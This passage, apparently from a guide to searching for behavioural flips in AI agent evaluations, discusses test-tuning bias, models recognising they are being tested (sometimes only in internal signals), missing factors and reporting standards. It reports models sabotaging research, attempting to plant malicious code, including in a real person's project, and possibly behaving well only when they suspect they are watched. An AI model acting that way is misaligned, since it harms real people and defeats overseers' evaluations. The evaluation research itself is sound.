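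The problem is hard to avoid when the behaviour is rare. When Järviniemi and colleagues first tried to build test settings, they typically saw no misbehaviour. Some settings needed only a couple of changes to produce it, while others needed about a dozen or extensive rewriting. The researchers tried each change on random combinations of factors, chose the models at random, and registered their main analyses in advance.

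They acknowledge that some bias may remain. They sampled goal conflicts and threats more often than they left them out, so they mostly saw how their changes worked with conflicts and threats present. Tuning may therefore have raised misbehaviour more in those conditions, which would exaggerate the effects of conflicts and threats. They consider this a minor limitation. A larger one is that all the settings were still designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to ordinary use. Testing a suspected cause in a new, untuned scenario would give better evidence.

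### Models that recognise the test

A search for flips deliberately produces unusual combinations of goals and facts, which can easily make a model suspect that it is being tested. If the depot agent suspects this, the suspicion may cause the flip.

Recent models often notice that a scenario may be a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave models research tasks that they could sabotage. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the 12-factor study, Järviniemi and colleagues found at least some suspicion in 35% of 54,398 transcripts, almost all of them from Claude 4.5 models. Goal conflicts and threats raised the odds of suspicion by at most a factor of about two, so the factors under test also changed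 how much the scenarios looked like tests.

Some newer models are even more suspicious. In the cybersecurity challenges, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of samples that its tool results were fabricated, which was true because another model was writing them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of samples, and the other models in less than 10%. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is significantly more likely than earlier ones to mention being tested.

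A search that examines only the model's words will miss much of its suspicion that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's internal signals suggested it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. In a breakdown by turn, suspicion appeared only in the internal signals in 6.5% of turns, while the model expressed it in words in 1.1%.

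A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. It may attack because it thinks its target is simulated, which makes it look more dangerous than it is, or behave unusually well because it thinks someone is checking its alignment. In the cybersecurity challenges, Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. The investigators could not confidently attribute this improvement to better alignment, because Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of samples and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

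They still advise treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model has said the situation isn't real. Their institute had learned this from an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real person's software project while stating that the person was simulated.

One remedy is to make the scenarios more realistic. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On ordinary coding tasks, even the best model could tell simulated sessions from real ones only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily, because the tasks were unusually sensitive. Suspicion caused by the task matters less if the system will be given the same tasks in real use, since it will presumably be just as suspicious there.

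The tester should also record how often the model suspects a test at the baseline and at each flip. If suspicion rises from 5% of runs to 60%, the listed factors may not be the direct cause of the flip. Comparing runs with and without suspicion at the same point can help, but the two groups may differ in other ways. With an open model, the tester can suppress the internal signs of suspicion and see whether the flip still occurs, as Anthropic's researchers did with the blackmail scenario.

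### Factors that nobody listed

No design can find a flip along a dimension that the tester left out. Suppose the depot agent also holds a shipment when the clinic's refrigerator has failed. The refrigerator isn't among the twelve factors, so none of the 200 points gives the agent a reason to think it has failed. Testing more points would shrink the 4.6% bound but wouldn't make this flip any easier to find.

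Asking a second team to list the factors independently gives a rough estimate of how many are missing. Suppose the first team lists 12 factors, the second lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second team found two-thirds of the first team's factors, so its 10 may be about two-thirds of all the factors that matter, which suggests a total of 15. The two lists contain 14 different factors, so about one is probably missing from both. If the teams think alike, more are missing than this estimate suggests. For testing safeguards against misuse, Shah and colleagues recommend separate internal experts or outside partners, because the people who built the safeguards may share blind spots.

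The results can also point to a missing factor. If the tester rewrites a scenario's background details but keeps all the listed factors the same, and the decision still changes, something in those details matters. Triggers are harder to discover this way. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in any of the four models they tested, but point out that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be detected, or in response to a trigger they didn't try.

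Real incidents sometimes expose gaps in testing, so any claim about a system's safety should be dated. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic discussed the change in its August 2026 risk report.

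### What a report on the search should state

A reader needs the following details to judge the result:

- the exact version of the system, its settings and tools, and the date of the test
- the baseline goals and facts, and how often the system made its baseline choice there
- every factor and its range, the evidence for that range, and any changes made after the first run
- who listed the factors, and which known ones they left out
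- how the tester chose the points, including the distribution for random points and any excluded combinations
- the number of points and runs for each method, including runs that crashed or ended without a decision
- the definition of a flip, the results of fresh runs, and how often neutral rewordings changed the decision
- the smallest set of changes that produces each flip, with its likelihood, nearness and cost
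- the bound from any independent random points without a flip
- how many versions of each scenario the tester tried, and how they chose the final one
- how often the system suspected a test, at the baseline and at each flip, and how the tester measured this
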